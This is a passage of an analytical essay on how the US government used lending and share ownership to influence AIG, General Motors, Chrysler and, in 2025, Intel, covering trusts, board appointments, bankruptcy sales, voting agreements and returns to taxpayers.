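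The trustees could vote on the election of directors and on other matters before AIG's shareholders. They had "absolute discretion" over how to vote, and two of them could act even if the third disagreed. However, they could not nominate anyone who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury in the previous year. They also needed the New York Fed's approval to sell any shares. None of them sat on AIG's board or supervised its managers.

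The trust agreement gave the trustees two aims, to maximize AIG's ability to repay the government and to avoid disrupting financial markets. These could conflict. Selling a large block of mortgage securities, for example, could let AIG repay more of its debt but might push down prices for everyone else. In October 2008 the future trustees sent Baxter a memo asking about this conflict and how independent they would be. The final agreement kept both aims but made them non-binding. The trustees understood that they owed their fiduciary duty to the Treasury, not to AIG's other shareholders.

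Two federal judges reached opposite conclusions about the trust's independence. In 2012 Judge Engelmayer dismissed a separate suit that Starr had brought against the New York Fed. He held that the New York Fed did not control AIG, because the trustees had discretion over voting and there were limits on whom they could nominate. Three years later Wheeler concluded that the trust was not independent, based on how it had worked in practice. The New York Fed had chosen trustees with close ties to the Federal Reserve. The trustees got their information about AIG through New York Fed staff and consulted the New York Fed before they voted or selected directors. The appeals court later threw out Wheeler's ruling on other grounds.

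Wheeler's description of how the trust worked in practice is more convincing than the trustees' own. The trustees told Congress that they consulted the New York Fed but did not answer to it, which may well be true, and the agreement did leave the final decision to them. But they did not attend AIG's board meetings, while Federal Reserve representatives attended nearly every one. The trustees learned about the company from its lender, so they were poorly placed to disagree with the lender.

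### What the government did as a lender

The loan came with a new chief executive, chosen by Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson. Paulson had less than a day to find one, and within three hours a colleague suggested Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate. Paulson immediately offered him the job. AIG's board formally appointed Liddy on September 18, two days after accepting the loan, when the government did not yet have any votes in the company. AIG's lawyer explained that the directors were carrying out what they had already agreed to.

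The New York Fed then stationed about 25 of its people at AIG, along with more than 100 from the Bank of New York Mellon. Bankers and lawyers also helped. They tracked AIG's cash and worked with its managers on strategy and pay. AIG became so used to asking permission that its lawyers checked with the New York Fed before paying $175,000 in legal fees to end a shareholder lawsuit.

The New York Fed also told AIG to stop negotiating with the banks that had bought its swaps, and took over the talks itself. In November 2008 it set up a company called Maiden Lane III, which bought the securities behind most of these swaps for about $27 billion. The banks kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had given them, so they received the full $62 billion that the swaps covered. Only UBS offered a discount, which was 2 percent and depended on the other banks doing the same.

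An ordinary owner of AIG would have wanted the banks to accept a discount. The Congressional Oversight Panel estimated that the government's stake bore about $28 billion of the lost collateral, and criticized the New York Fed for limiting its own bargaining power. The New York Fed feared that pressure on the banks would cause another downgrade and unsettle the markets. The danger was real, since paying a bank less than it was owed without its consent could have put AIG in default on its other contracts with that bank. Even so, the decision to pay the banks in full put the stability of the financial system ahead of the value of the government's shares.

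The lender's contribution to AIG's asset sales is harder to determine. By June 2010 AIG had completed or announced sales worth $66 billion, including the planned sale of its Asian life insurer, AIA, which had just fallen through. AIG had been considering large sales before the rescue, and the New York Fed told the panel that the sales followed AIG's own plan. That plan also changed when new managers took over. Earlier executives had wanted to sell businesses that made up 65 percent of the company, while their successors aimed to sell little more than 35 percent.

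By covering AIG's debts, the government mainly gave the company time to wait for better prices instead of selling everything during the crisis. In December 2009 the New York Fed also accepted preferred interests in two foreign life insurers, AIA and ALICO, in place of $25 billion of debt, which let AIG reduce its loan before it had found buyers for either business.

### What the votes added

Once the trust had its shares, it could elect directors without anyone else's support. It hired a recruitment firm to find candidates and proposed them at AIG's annual meeting in June 2009. After the 2010 meeting, the trust's nominees held 11 of the 13 seats. The Treasury had appointed the other two directors that April, using a right in its own preferred stock that took effect when AIG missed four quarterly dividends.

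The lender had started replacing the board before the trust existed. In October 2008 Dahlgren was recommending new directors to Geithner, and reported that one existing director was prepared to resign when Liddy asked. The votes meant the government could finish replacing the board even if the remaining directors refused to leave. They would also have let it keep control of the board after AIG repaid the loan.

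The trust could outvote all other shareholders in an ordinary election, but its votes were less useful when the government wanted to convert the trust's preferred stock into common stock. The trust was supposed to receive more than 11 billion common shares. AIG's charter authorized only about 5 billion, and AIG had already issued roughly 3 billion of them. Under Delaware law, common shareholders had the right to vote separately on any increase in the authorized number, and the trust's preferred stock did not count in that vote. AIG confirmed this in court after a group of shareholders sued in November 2008.

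A reverse stock split, which shareholders approved on June 30, 2009, solved the problem by combining every 20 common shares into one. Issued shares fell to about 150 million, but the authorized number stayed at 5 billion, which left about 4.85 billion available. The trust's conversion now required only about 563 million. Because the authorized number had not changed, the common shareholders did not get a separate vote.

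Starr argued that the government had planned the split to get around them. Wheeler found too little evidence for this. AIG's share price had fallen below $1, the minimum for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, and its chief financial officer had suggested the split to raise the price. Of the common shares voted, 85 percent were in favor, including Starr's own. The split helped the government greatly, but it is weak evidence of what the trust could force on other shareholders.

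### The bonuses of March 2009

In March 2009 AIG paid about $168 million to roughly 400 employees of AIG Financial Products, the business whose swaps had nearly bankrupted it. Before the rescue, AIG had promised the unit's employees about $475 million over two years to keep them from leaving. The public was outraged, and members of Congress wanted to know why the government had not stopped the payments. By then the trust held 77.9 percent of the votes, but lawyers for AIG, the New York Fed and the Treasury had reviewed the contracts and concluded that AIG had to pay.

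A company is legally separate from its shareholders, and its contracts stay in force when the shareholders change. The trust could elect directors, and those directors could decide what AIG promised employees in the future, but they needed the employees' consent to change an existing promise. If the board had refused to pay, the employees could have sued AIG for the money.

Bankruptcy would have given the government more power. A bankrupt company can get out of many of its contracts, and whoever finances it during the bankruptcy strongly influences which ones it keeps. The Congressional Oversight Panel argued that the government gave up this power when it chose to keep AIG out of bankruptcy. That choice also weakened the government's position with the banks that held AIG's swaps.

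The government could still have tried to negotiate. The New York Fed learned about the bonuses in November 2008, when AIG badly needed more help, but did not tell the Treasury until the end of February. The panel questioned why it had not pushed for new terms. There was a reasonable case for paying the bonuses, since AIG needed people who understood the remaining trades and could close them safely. But the Treasury had little time to consider that case before the payments became public.

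Afterward, the government used its money and its legal powers. The Treasury reduced its planned investment by $165 million and required AIG to pay it a fee of the same size. Employees pledged to return $45 million. Under rules for companies that received TARP money, AIG also needed approval from Kenneth Feinberg, the Treasury's special master, for the pay of its 25 most senior executives. Feinberg had the same power over Bank of America, where the government had almost no votes.

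### Conversion, sale and return

AIG and the government completed their exit plan on January 14, 2011. AIG paid the New York Fed $21 billion in cash, which paid off the original loan. The trust converted its preferred stock into 562.9 million common shares, transferred them to the Treasury and dissolved. The Treasury exchanged its TARP preferred stock for another 1.09 billion shares and then held 92.1 percent of AIG's common stock. The other shareholders' stake fell to 7.9 percent, but AIG gave them ten-year warrants to buy more shares at $45 each.

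As long as the Treasury owned more than 33 percent of AIG's voting shares, it also had a contractual right to control the terms and price of any share offering it took part in, even if AIG was selling new shares in the same offering. A majority shareholder does not normally have this right, because the board decides when to issue stock and at what price. The right kept AIG's need for cash from determining the price at which the government sold its own shares.

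The Treasury sold its shares in six public offerings between May 2011 and December 2012, at $29 to $32.50 a share, for a total of $51.6 billion. Yale New Bagehot reports a gain of $4.1 billion on the stock, the difference between these proceeds and the roughly $47.5 billion of TARP money the Treasury had invested in AIG's preferred stock.

That gain depended on the shares from the trust. They accounted for about $17.6 billion of the proceeds and had cost the government only $500,000 beyond its promise to lend. The shares the Treasury received for its TARP investment sold for about $34 billion, some $13.5 billion less than it had paid.

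The return on the whole rescue was about $22.7 billion. Wheeler described this amount as profit on the stock, but Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman during the rescue, testified that a return of about $23 billion came from all the assistance to AIG. Bernanke's account fits the other figures better. The original loan earned $6.7 billion in interest and fees, and Maiden Lane III gained $6.6 billion. A similar company that bought mortgage securities from AIG itself made $2.8 billion. Together with the $4.1 billion from the stock, these amounts total $20.2 billion.

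The government could not count on this profit when it committed the money. Its total commitment reached about $182 billion, and as late as June 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion. The final profit is not adjusted for that risk, so it overstates how good an investment the rescue was.

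## Using ownership to restructure a company: General Motors and Chrysler

The government kept AIG out of bankruptcy but put General Motors and Chrysler through it. In each case a new company, financed mostly by the Treasury, bought the old company's best assets and left many of its debts behind. This let the Treasury help decide who would own the new carmakers and who would sit on their boards. Most of those decisions came before the government owned any shares.

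### Loans with conditions

Americans bought 17.3 million cars and light trucks in 2000 but only 13.2 million in 2008. About 90 percent of buyers borrow to pay for a car, so the financial crisis hurt sales. It also made it harder for the carmakers to borrow. By early December 2008, GM and Chrysler could not raise enough money to keep operating. After a $14 billion rescue bill failed in the Senate, the Bush administration lent both companies money from TARP. The administration estimated that their collapse would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs.

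GM borrowed $13.4 billion from the government and Chrysler $4 billion. The interest rate was 3 percentage points above LIBOR, compared with 8.5 points in AIG's first loan. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *September Oversight Report* (2009), the main condition was that each company show it could become viable, meaning it would have a positive value after all its future costs and could repay the government in full. The loan terms also set targets for each company to swap two-thirds of its unsecured debt for shares, cut its labor costs and renegotiate what it owed for retired workers' health care. Covenants required both companies to sell their interests in private jets and to get approval before paying bonuses to certain executives.

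GM and Chrysler delivered their plans on February 17, 2009. By then President Obama had taken office and set up a task force under Treasury Secretary Geithner and Lawrence Summers, his chief economic adviser. A Treasury "auto team" did most of the work. Its leaders were Steven Rattner, who had co-founded a private equity firm, and Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had advised the president of the steelworkers' union.

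### The government rejects both plans

GM proposed to close plants, cut jobs and dealers, and drop the Saturn, Saab and Hummer brands. The auto team thought the plan relied on wishful assumptions. GM's market share had fallen by about 0.7 percent a year for three decades, but the plan assumed it would fall by only 0.3 percent a year. The cost of obligations to retired workers was also rising so fast that GM would need to sell almost a million more cars in both 2013 and 2014 to cover it. On March 30 Obama gave GM 60 days to write a much more aggressive plan, and enough money to operate in the meantime.

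Obama also announced that GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, was leaving. Fritz Henderson, the chief operating officer, took over. The government was still only a lender and had no votes in GM, so the board could legally have kept Wagoner. But GM was about to run out of cash, and the Treasury was deciding whether to lend it more. Over the next two months GM borrowed another $6.36 billion from the Treasury.

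Chrysler was in worse shape. Its plan gave the government three options: lend it $11 billion so it could continue alone, support an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat, or let it wind down in bankruptcy. The auto team ruled out the first option because it thought Chrysler was too small, sold the wrong mix of vehicles and depended too heavily on one region. It gave Chrysler 30 days to complete a deal with Fiat and win the support of its creditors and workers. The government would consider lending up to $6 billion more if Chrysler succeeded, and nothing more if it failed.

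When the government chose Fiat as Chrysler's partner, Fiat was the only willing candidate left. Chrysler had been looking for a partner since 2007. Its talks with Nissan had produced only some joint production agreements, and GM had broken off merger talks in November 2008. Both companies refused to resume talks after the first government loan. The government therefore had to choose between a partnership with Fiat and closing Chrysler.

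### Buying the carmakers out of bankruptcy

A company in bankruptcy usually negotiates a reorganization plan that its creditors vote on. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it move faster by selling its assets with a judge's approval, and its creditors share the proceeds. The buyer leaves most of the old debts behind but can choose to take on particular contracts. It can also give its own shares to anyone it likes, because those shares never belonged to the bankrupt company.

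Chrysler owed $6.9 billion to lenders whose loans were secured on nearly all its assets. The Treasury offered them $2 billion. Lenders holding 30 percent of the debt refused, and Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30. Forty-two days later the new Chrysler bought the business for the same $2 billion, which gave the lenders about 29 cents on the dollar. Chrysler's owners, the private equity firm Cerberus and the German carmaker Daimler, lost their shares.

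A trust that paid for the health care of retired members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) did much better. Chrysler owed it about $8 billion, with no collateral, so the trust ranked behind the secured lenders. It got nothing from the old company, but the new company gave it a $4.6 billion note and most of its own shares, as part of a deal in which the union accepted lower pay and benefits.

Three Indiana pension funds among the lenders objected that this reversed the usual order of payment. The courts disagreed, reasoning that the lenders had received more than a liquidation would have paid them, and that shares in the new company were given in return for new contributions, such as the government's loans and Fiat's technology. The appeals court also noted that the lenders' agreement let a majority consent on behalf of all. Four banks that had received TARP money held about 70 percent of the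 debt, and the funds argued that the majority had been bullied into accepting, but they produced no evidence of this.

Barry Adler, a bankruptcy professor whom the panel asked to review the cases, had a better objection. Anyone who wanted to outbid the new Chrysler also had to take on the obligations to the UAW trust, and had very little time to prepare a bid. Without those conditions, Adler argued, somebody might have offered more, so nobody can know whether the lenders got what the assets were worth. In practice, a rival bidder would have needed billions of dollars in the middle of a credit crisis. Still, the Treasury helped structure the sale while financing the buyer, and an ordinary lender would have struggled to get the other creditors to accept such terms.

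GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, and the sale to the new company closed on July 10. The Treasury had lent GM another $30.1 billion to get through the process. This time most of the assets were bought with a credit bid, in which a lender cancels debt instead of paying cash. The American and Canadian governments gave up about $45 billion in loans this way. GM's other secured lenders got back all of the roughly $6 billion they were owed, which removed the complaint that had caused most of the trouble at Chrysler. Holders of $27.1 billion in unsecured bonds had to share a tenth of the new company with other unsecured creditors, and the old shareholders got nothing.

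The new GM kept four brands: Chevrolet, Cadillac, Buick and GMC. The old company could break even only if Americans bought more than 16 million vehicles a year from all manufacturers combined. The Treasury expected the new company to break even at 10 million.

### Who owned the new companies

The Treasury became GM's majority owner. The figures below are rounded, and the thirteenth board seat went to the chief executive.

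| Owner of the new GM | Common stock | Other payment | First board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury | About 61 percent | $2.1 billion of preferred stock, about $7.1 billion of debt | 10 |
| UAW health trust | 17.5 percent | $6.5 billion of preferred stock, a $2.5 billion note, warrants for 2.5 percent | 1 |
| Canada and Ontario | About 12 percent | $1.7 billion of debt and preferred stock | 1 |
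| Old GM's unsecured creditors | 10 percent | Warrants for 15 percent | None |

At Chrysler, Fiat could earn another 15 percent in three steps by meeting performance targets. The other owners' percentages would then fall.

| Owner of the new Chrysler | At the start | If Fiat met every target | First board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW health trust | 67.7 percent | 55 percent | 1 |
| Fiat | 20 percent | 35 percent | 3 |
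| U.S. Treasury | 9.85 percent | 8 percent | 4 |
| Canada and Ontario | 2.46 percent | 2 percent | 1 |

Seats on Chrysler's board bore almost no relation to ownership stakes. The Treasury held less than a tenth of the company but filled four of the nine seats, including the chairman's, while the UAW trust held two-thirds and filled only one, because it had agreed to have no governance rights beyond that seat. The trust existed mainly to pay medical bills, and it needed the shares to become valuable so that it could sell them.

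### Choosing GM's directors

General Motors' *Stockholders Agreement* (2009) set out how the owners would fill the board's 13 seats. The Treasury named ten directors, at most five of whom could come from the old GM's board. Canada named one, and the UAW trust named one with the union's consent. At least two-thirds of the board had to be independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. Those rules concern independence from the company, not the government, so they alone would not have kept the Treasury from appointing people close to it.

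The Treasury mostly picked experienced executives. Edward Whitacre, a former chairman of AT&T, became GM's chairman. The other directors included Daniel Akerson of the private equity firm Carlyle and Neville Isdell, who had run Coca-Cola. Bloom told the panel that the auto team had helped recruit many of the new directors at both companies.

After the first appointments, GM's board would nominate candidates. The Treasury could propose a competing slate, but had to tell Canada first, normally at least 150 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. Canada could then add its own candidates in proportion to its share of the two governments' combined stake. Canada held 12 percent and the Treasury 61, so Canada could have named about two of the 13. Both governments would then have to vote for the joint slate. If Canada stayed out, the Treasury could run its own candidates, but Canada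 would not have to support them.

The UAW trust could not vote its GM shares as it chose. The agreement also committed the two governments to take part in shareholder meetings so that there would be a quorum, the minimum number of shares a meeting needs to be valid. Together they held about 73 percent of GM, so if they had stayed away to show that they were passive, no shareholder vote would have been valid.

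### The government's rules for itself

On May 31, 2009, the day before GM's bankruptcy, the administration published four principles for managing its shares in private companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009) gives them in full:

1. The government does not want to own shares any longer than necessary and will sell them as soon as practicable.
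2. When a company asks for substantial help, the government may first set conditions, including a restructuring and changes to the board.
3. Once those conditions are in place, it will manage its stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner." It will not interfere in daily operations, and no government employee will sit on the board or work for the company.
4. It will vote only on core matters, such as the election of directors and major corporate transactions.

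KPBS (2009) reported that Obama called the government a "reluctant shareholder." John Boehner, the House Republican leader, answered that the government was now "firmly in the business of running companies using taxpayer dollars."

The second principle is important because the hands-off promise began only after the government had set its conditions. At GM and Chrysler, those conditions included new owners, new boards and new labor contracts. The government could keep the promise without giving up much, since it had already made the changes it cared about most. The principles were a statement of policy, so a later administration could have dropped them.

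### Dealers, factories and pay

Chrysler decided to close 789 of its nearly 3,200 American dealerships, which employed more than 40,000 people. GM told about 1,300 of its roughly 6,000 dealers that they would close by the end of 2010. State laws normally let a carmaker end a dealer's contract only for good cause, but bankruptcy gave the companies much more freedom. Both argued that they had too many dealers for the number of cars they sold. Chrysler sold fewer cars than Toyota in the United States but would still have many more dealers after the cuts.

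Bloom testified that the government had not chosen which dealers to close. That seems to be true, but the government did influence how many closed. The auto team rejected GM's February plan partly because of the company's large network of underperforming dealers, and GM could not get more money without a tougher plan. This gave GM a strong reason to close more dealers without the government naming them.

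The record on factories is similar. Obama promised that GM, not the government, would decide where to open a plant and what kind of car to build. Bloom told the panel that making the companies build more vehicles in the United States would be inconsistent with the administration's goals. Yet the document that set out the four principles also included a plan for GM to build a new small car in an idle UAW factory. The car would help raise the U.S.-made share of GM's American sales from about 66 percent to more than 70 percent. GM may have had good business reasons for the plan, and it also planned to close 11 facilities and idle three more. But the decision about what to build and where was part of the deal under which GM received $30.1 billion.

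Pay was the clearest exception to the hands-off rule. GM's directors and Wagoner cut their pay for 2009 to one dollar as part of the restructuring, and several other executives took cuts of 10 to 30 percent. After the bankruptcies, the Treasury's special master reviewed the new management teams' pay under the same TARP rules that applied to AIG, so the government still set conditions on pay after promising to leave the companies alone.

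### Pressure from Congress and abroad

The dealers had support in Congress because nearly every district has dealerships. A Senate committee summoned executives of both companies to explain the closures, ABC7 New York reported. In July 2009 the House passed a spending bill with an amendment that would have forced GM and Chrysler to reinstate the dealers' contracts. The administration opposed the amendment. Bloom warned that private investors would hesitate to invest in the companies if Congress could overturn their business decisions whenever it disagreed with them. In December Congress passed a milder law that let closed dealers take their cases to arbitration.

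In this dispute the administration kept to its rules and accepted some political damage for doing so. But the Treasury's restraint as a shareholder could not bind Congress, which could change the dealers' contracts without owning shares. Foreign governments did not fully trust the promise of restraint either. When GM was trying to sell Opel, its German subsidiary, the German government pressured Washington.

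The government also helped the carmakers through legislation. In the summer of 2009, Cash for Clunkers paid people to trade in old cars for more efficient ones, which led to nearly 700,000 purchases. Buyers could choose any manufacturer, so the program is weak evidence that the government favored its own companies, but it shows how hard it is to separate the government's interests as an owner from ordinary policy.

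The panel recommended that the Treasury move its shares into an independent trust, as the New York Fed had done with its AIG shares, but the Treasury kept them.

### What the hands-off policy cost

The Congressional Oversight Panel's *January Oversight Report* (2011) raised the opposite worry, that the Treasury was too passive. Officials said they would not have intervened even if one of the companies had announced an entirely unrealistic business plan. That was a strange position for an investor with tens of billions of dollars at stake, and it was more hands-off than the published principles required. Those principles let the Treasury vote on directors, so it could have replaced a board that approved such a plan.

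GM's purchase of AmeriCredit was a more realistic test. AmeriCredit made car loans to people with poor credit. The Treasury also owned a large stake in GMAC, later renamed Ally Financial, which had long provided most of the financing for GM's dealers. A lender owned by GM might compete with Ally and make it harder for Ally to repay the government. The Treasury did not try to block the purchase, and the panel thought the Treasury might have failed to explore options that would have benefited the public.

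The Treasury was probably right to leave this decision to GM. GM's directors owed their duty to GM, and a controlling shareholder who blocks a good purchase to protect another of its investments risks a lawsuit from the other owners. Courts have been strict even when the motive was less selfish. In 1919 Michigan's highest court ruled against Henry Ford, who wanted to keep profits in the business to employ more people instead of paying the dividends other shareholders expected. A hands-off rule gave the Treasury some protection against such claims.

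It is harder to say whether a passive owner could change GM's culture. Rattner had described the company's cultural problems as just as fundamental to the job as its finances. In 2009 the panel doubted that occasionally voting on directors would be enough. It suggested the approach of private equity firms, which work closely with managers in the first months of an investment, agree on a strategy and then step back. The auto team did something similar, but it spent most of its effort on the companies before the government owned them.

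### A small stake and a large influence

The government held 61 percent of GM and less than 10 percent of Chrysler, but its early influence on the two companies was similar. At both, it rejected the business plan, financed the bankruptcy and helped choose the board. It could have done some of this at GM by voting its shares, but its stake in Chrysler was too small for that. Even so, it arguably changed Chrysler more. The company got a foreign partner, a new management team and a chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, who already ran Fiat.

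The Treasury provided about $8.5 billion for Chrysler's bankruptcy and restart when nobody else was offering to. This financing gave it enough influence to ask for four board seats and insist on a partnership with Fiat without asking for many shares.

This kind of influence did not last. Once Chrysler had the money and the new owners had signed their agreements, the Treasury was a small shareholder among larger ones. By January 2011 the panel found that the Treasury had very little influence over when Chrysler would sell shares to the public, then one of the most likely ways for the government to recover its money. At GM the Treasury had a majority until late 2010 and could have replaced the directors at any time until then if it had been willing to break its own policy. The new GM also owed it $7.07 billion under U.S. Treasury's *Secured Credit Agreement* (2009).

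A government that wants to change a company once may need only a loan and a firm deadline. If it expects to disagree with the managers years later, it has to get lasting rights while the company still needs its money.

### Getting out, and what it cost

GM returned to the stock market on November 18, 2010. The Treasury sold $13.5 billion of its shares at $33.00 each, although it needed an average of $44.59 to recover its whole investment. The shortfall on the roughly 410 million shares it sold was nearly $5 billion, and later sales would have to fetch more than $44.59 a share to make up for it. The Treasury explained that it wanted to end government ownership as quickly as possible. That was its first principle, but it conflicted with the third, which included a promise to protect the taxpayers' investment.

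The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013. It had lent GM $49.5 billion before and during the bankruptcy, excluding a small loan for customers' warranties. Law & Liberty's *The Corporatist Legacy of the Auto Bailouts*, a critical commentary, puts the loss at $10 billion, about a fifth of that amount. It adds that special tax treatment saved GM billions of dollars. Comparing only what the Treasury lent and recovered omits this tax benefit.

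In September 2009 the panel reported that the Treasury was highly unlikely to recover about $5.4 billion of its loans to the old Chrysler. By the start of 2011 the Treasury had lost $3.5 billion on those loans. Fiat bought the Treasury's remaining Chrysler shares later that year.

Official estimates for the rescue as a whole are hard to compare because they cover different things at different dates. The Treasury used $85 billion of TARP funds to support the industry, including finance companies and parts suppliers as well as the two carmakers. In 2009 the Treasury expected much lower recoveries on about $23 billion of its initial loans. The Congressional Budget Office was more pessimistic, but the panel's 2009 report describes the office's $40 billion figure as the increase over an earlier estimate, while the 2011 report describes it as the total expected loss. By January 2011 the budget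 office had lowered its estimate to $19 billion, which mainly shows how much the outcome depended on GM's share price.

Bloom told the panel that the best measure of success was whether taxpayers got their money back. By that measure the GM investment failed, losing $10 billion. CSIS nevertheless calls the rescue highly successful and cites it as a case where returns offset the original cost, which the GM figures do not support. The better defense is that the government never expected a normal return and was paying to prevent mass unemployment in a recession. If the estimate that 1.1 million jobs were at risk was roughly right, the loss on GM was cheap. But that estimate assumed a disorderly collapse, and it came from officials who were arguing for the loans.

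The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that an ordinary bankruptcy, perhaps with less intrusive help, might well have saved both companies. This is plausible for some of GM's brands and factories, which private buyers might have wanted eventually. It is less convincing for the winter of 2008, when the Bush administration and many people in the markets doubted that anyone would finance two bankruptcies of this size. Ford avoided the problem because it had arranged a large credit line in 2006, but it then had to compete with two rivals that had shed much of their debt with the government's help.

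## Negotiating a minority stake without a board seat: Intel

AIG and the carmakers were about to run out of cash when the government set its terms. Intel was losing money in August 2025 but could still raise capital, and four days before its deal with the government, it agreed to sell new shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. The government's leverage over Intel came from grants it had promised but not yet paid, and from the president's recent call for Intel's chief executive to resign.

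### From the president's post to a signed contract

Intel lost about $19 billion in 2024, and its share price had roughly halved by the time its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left that December. Under its main grant agreement, signed in November 2024, Intel was to receive up to $7.8 billion as it reached milestones on factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel's finance chief called the agreement "ironclad," as Paisner recounts in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). But in March 2025, President Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signaled that he might withhold grants. By late June, Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million it had already earned.

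On August 5 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about the new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Cotton raised Tan's investments in Chinese companies and his years running Cadence, which had pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Two days later Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately." He gave no evidence of a specific conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025).

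Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House on August 11, and Trump's tone changed at once. *Trump says Intel CEO has ‘amazing story,’ sets Cabinet talks* (Woodhouse, 2025) reported that cabinet members would continue the discussions over the following days. Trump later said he had suggested at the meeting that Intel give the United States 10 percent of the company, and that Tan had agreed to consider it.

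Lutnick has claimed that Tan had already told him he did not want the CHIPS Act money. CTech, an Israeli business news site, noted that neither man explained why. The claim is convenient for the government because it makes the shares look less like something Intel had to give up to get money it wanted. It is also hard to reconcile with Intel's request for the $850 million.

Intel's board discussed the government's demands on August 14, 20 and 22. Paisner argues that Trump and Tan had settled everything on August 11 and that the meetings were for show. The court documents described by Stan show that the board had doubts, and its August 20 minutes record that the proposed economic terms were not attractive to Intel in their current form. David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who warned Intel that this was not a negotiation, told its finance chief that the president expected to announce the deal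 that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider how valuable it would be to have the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors approved the deal on Friday, August 22.

Intel's lawyers say the board bargained for better terms, and both sides may be partly right. Trump suggested a 10 percent stake and the final figure was 9.9 percent, so the directors probably had little influence over the size. But several of the other terms favor Intel, or at least its directors.

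Paisner also objects to the board's choice of lawyers. He alleges that the law firm Skadden, which advised Intel, had promised the administration in March 2025 that it would do $100 million of free legal work, some of it for the Commerce Department. Intel was relying on Skadden's advice to decide whether to resist that same department, though this does not show that the advice was bad.

The contract describes the deal in much calmer terms. According to its opening recitals, Intel requested the money and agreed to issue shares as "appropriate compensation" for it. Intel also agreed to pay Commerce's legal costs. Lutnick and Tan signed for the two parties, and Trump signed as well.

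### Money, shares and an escrow account

The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion in return for 433.3 million new shares. The contract splits both into two parts.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | When Commerce receives the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS Act grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | As soon as it pays the grants |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | In stages, as it pays Intel |
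| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 | |

Intel is holding the 158.7 million Secure Enclave shares in escrow for Commerce until the money arrives. Commerce has no votes or economic rights in the shares until Intel releases them. With only the first 274.6 million shares, Commerce could cast about 6 percent of Intel's votes.

If some of the Secure Enclave money hasn't been paid when the payment period ends, Commerce gets half of the shares still in escrow for free and Intel cancels the other half, whatever the reason for the shortfall. If the government paid nothing under the program, it would still receive about 79 million shares.

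The stake is also slightly smaller than the usual figure of 9.9 percent suggests. The 433.3 million shares are 9.9 percent of the 4.377 billion that Intel had in June 2025, before it issued any to the government. They are about 9 percent of the enlarged total, so the 9.9 percent figure is not fully diluted, although Bloomberg described it that way at the time.

Paisner goes too far in arguing that Intel received no meaningful consideration because the government only promised to pay what it already owed. Of the $5.7 billion in unpaid grants, Intel had earned and claimed only $850 million by late June. The rest depended on construction milestones, and Commerce could suspend or cancel payments if Intel failed to finish a project on time. In July Tan announced that Intel would slow construction in Ohio, so some of this money was probably at risk. The new contract sped up the payments and discharged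 Intel's obligations under the grant agreement as far as the law allowed, although the Secure Enclave conditions stayed in place.

The trade was an odd one for the government because Commerce gave up most of its contractual hold over what Intel builds in exchange for a claim on the company's profits. Under the grant agreement, the government could withhold billions of dollars if Intel didn't build the factories, a right it doesn't have as a shareholder.

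By selling shares instead of receiving grants, Intel also gave up a reduction in its future operating costs. It warned investors that other government bodies might now ask for shares in return for grants they had already agreed to pay.

### Voting shares that follow the board

The Commerce Department received Intel common stock, the same class that trades on Nasdaq. These shares carry votes, which Commerce has only promised to cast with the board. Fortune (2025) was therefore wrong to report that the government "can't vote with its shares," though the simplification is understandable.

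The Commerce Department must vote its Intel shares and make sure they count toward the quorum. If the government held non-voting stock, Intel's other shareholders would decide every election among themselves. Commerce can join other shareholders in acting by written consent, without a meeting, only if the board recommends it.

Commerce may vote as it likes on proposals that would:

- cause Intel to violate the share agreement or the warrant;
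- end Intel's relationship with the federal government, or materially harm it;
- materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

It also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is the broadest. Suppose the board recommended a merger with a foreign chipmaker, and the Defense Department threatened to stop buying from the combined company. Commerce could vote against the merger, arguing that it would harm the relationship. The contract does not define "relationship" or name anyone to settle disputes, so the two sides would have to go to federal court. With about 9 percent of the votes, Commerce could not block the merger alone, but it could decide a close vote.

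Congress could also release the government from its voting promise. The contract lets Commerce amend any term without Intel's consent if a new federal statute requires it, so a law requiring agencies to vote their shares independently would override the promise.

Paisner's objection to this arrangement is stronger than his argument about consideration. He points out that Intel could have issued non-voting stock, which would have kept the government out of its elections without helping the directors stay in office. The best reply is that common stock already has a market and is easier for the government to sell. That may explain the choice of shares, but not why the votes had to go to the board. Commerce could, for example, have promised to vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

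Intel announced that the government would have no information rights, but Commerce presumably keeps the ordinary shareholder's right to inspect records. Paisner used that right to obtain Intel's board documents after Intel first refused.

### A warrant against selling the foundry

On August 8, two weeks before the deal, four former Intel directors publicly called for the company to separate its foundry business. They argued that only a dramatic break could restore Intel's competitiveness and protect national security (Fortune, 2025). The government wanted Intel to keep the foundry.

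The warrant's 51 percent threshold leaves Intel free to sell up to 49 percent of the foundry. Intel can also move the business into a subsidiary, because the contract excludes internal reorganizations. If Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51 percent before late August 2030, Commerce can claim any value above $20 per share on 240.5 million Intel shares, which is 5 percent of the company's shares after the original deal.

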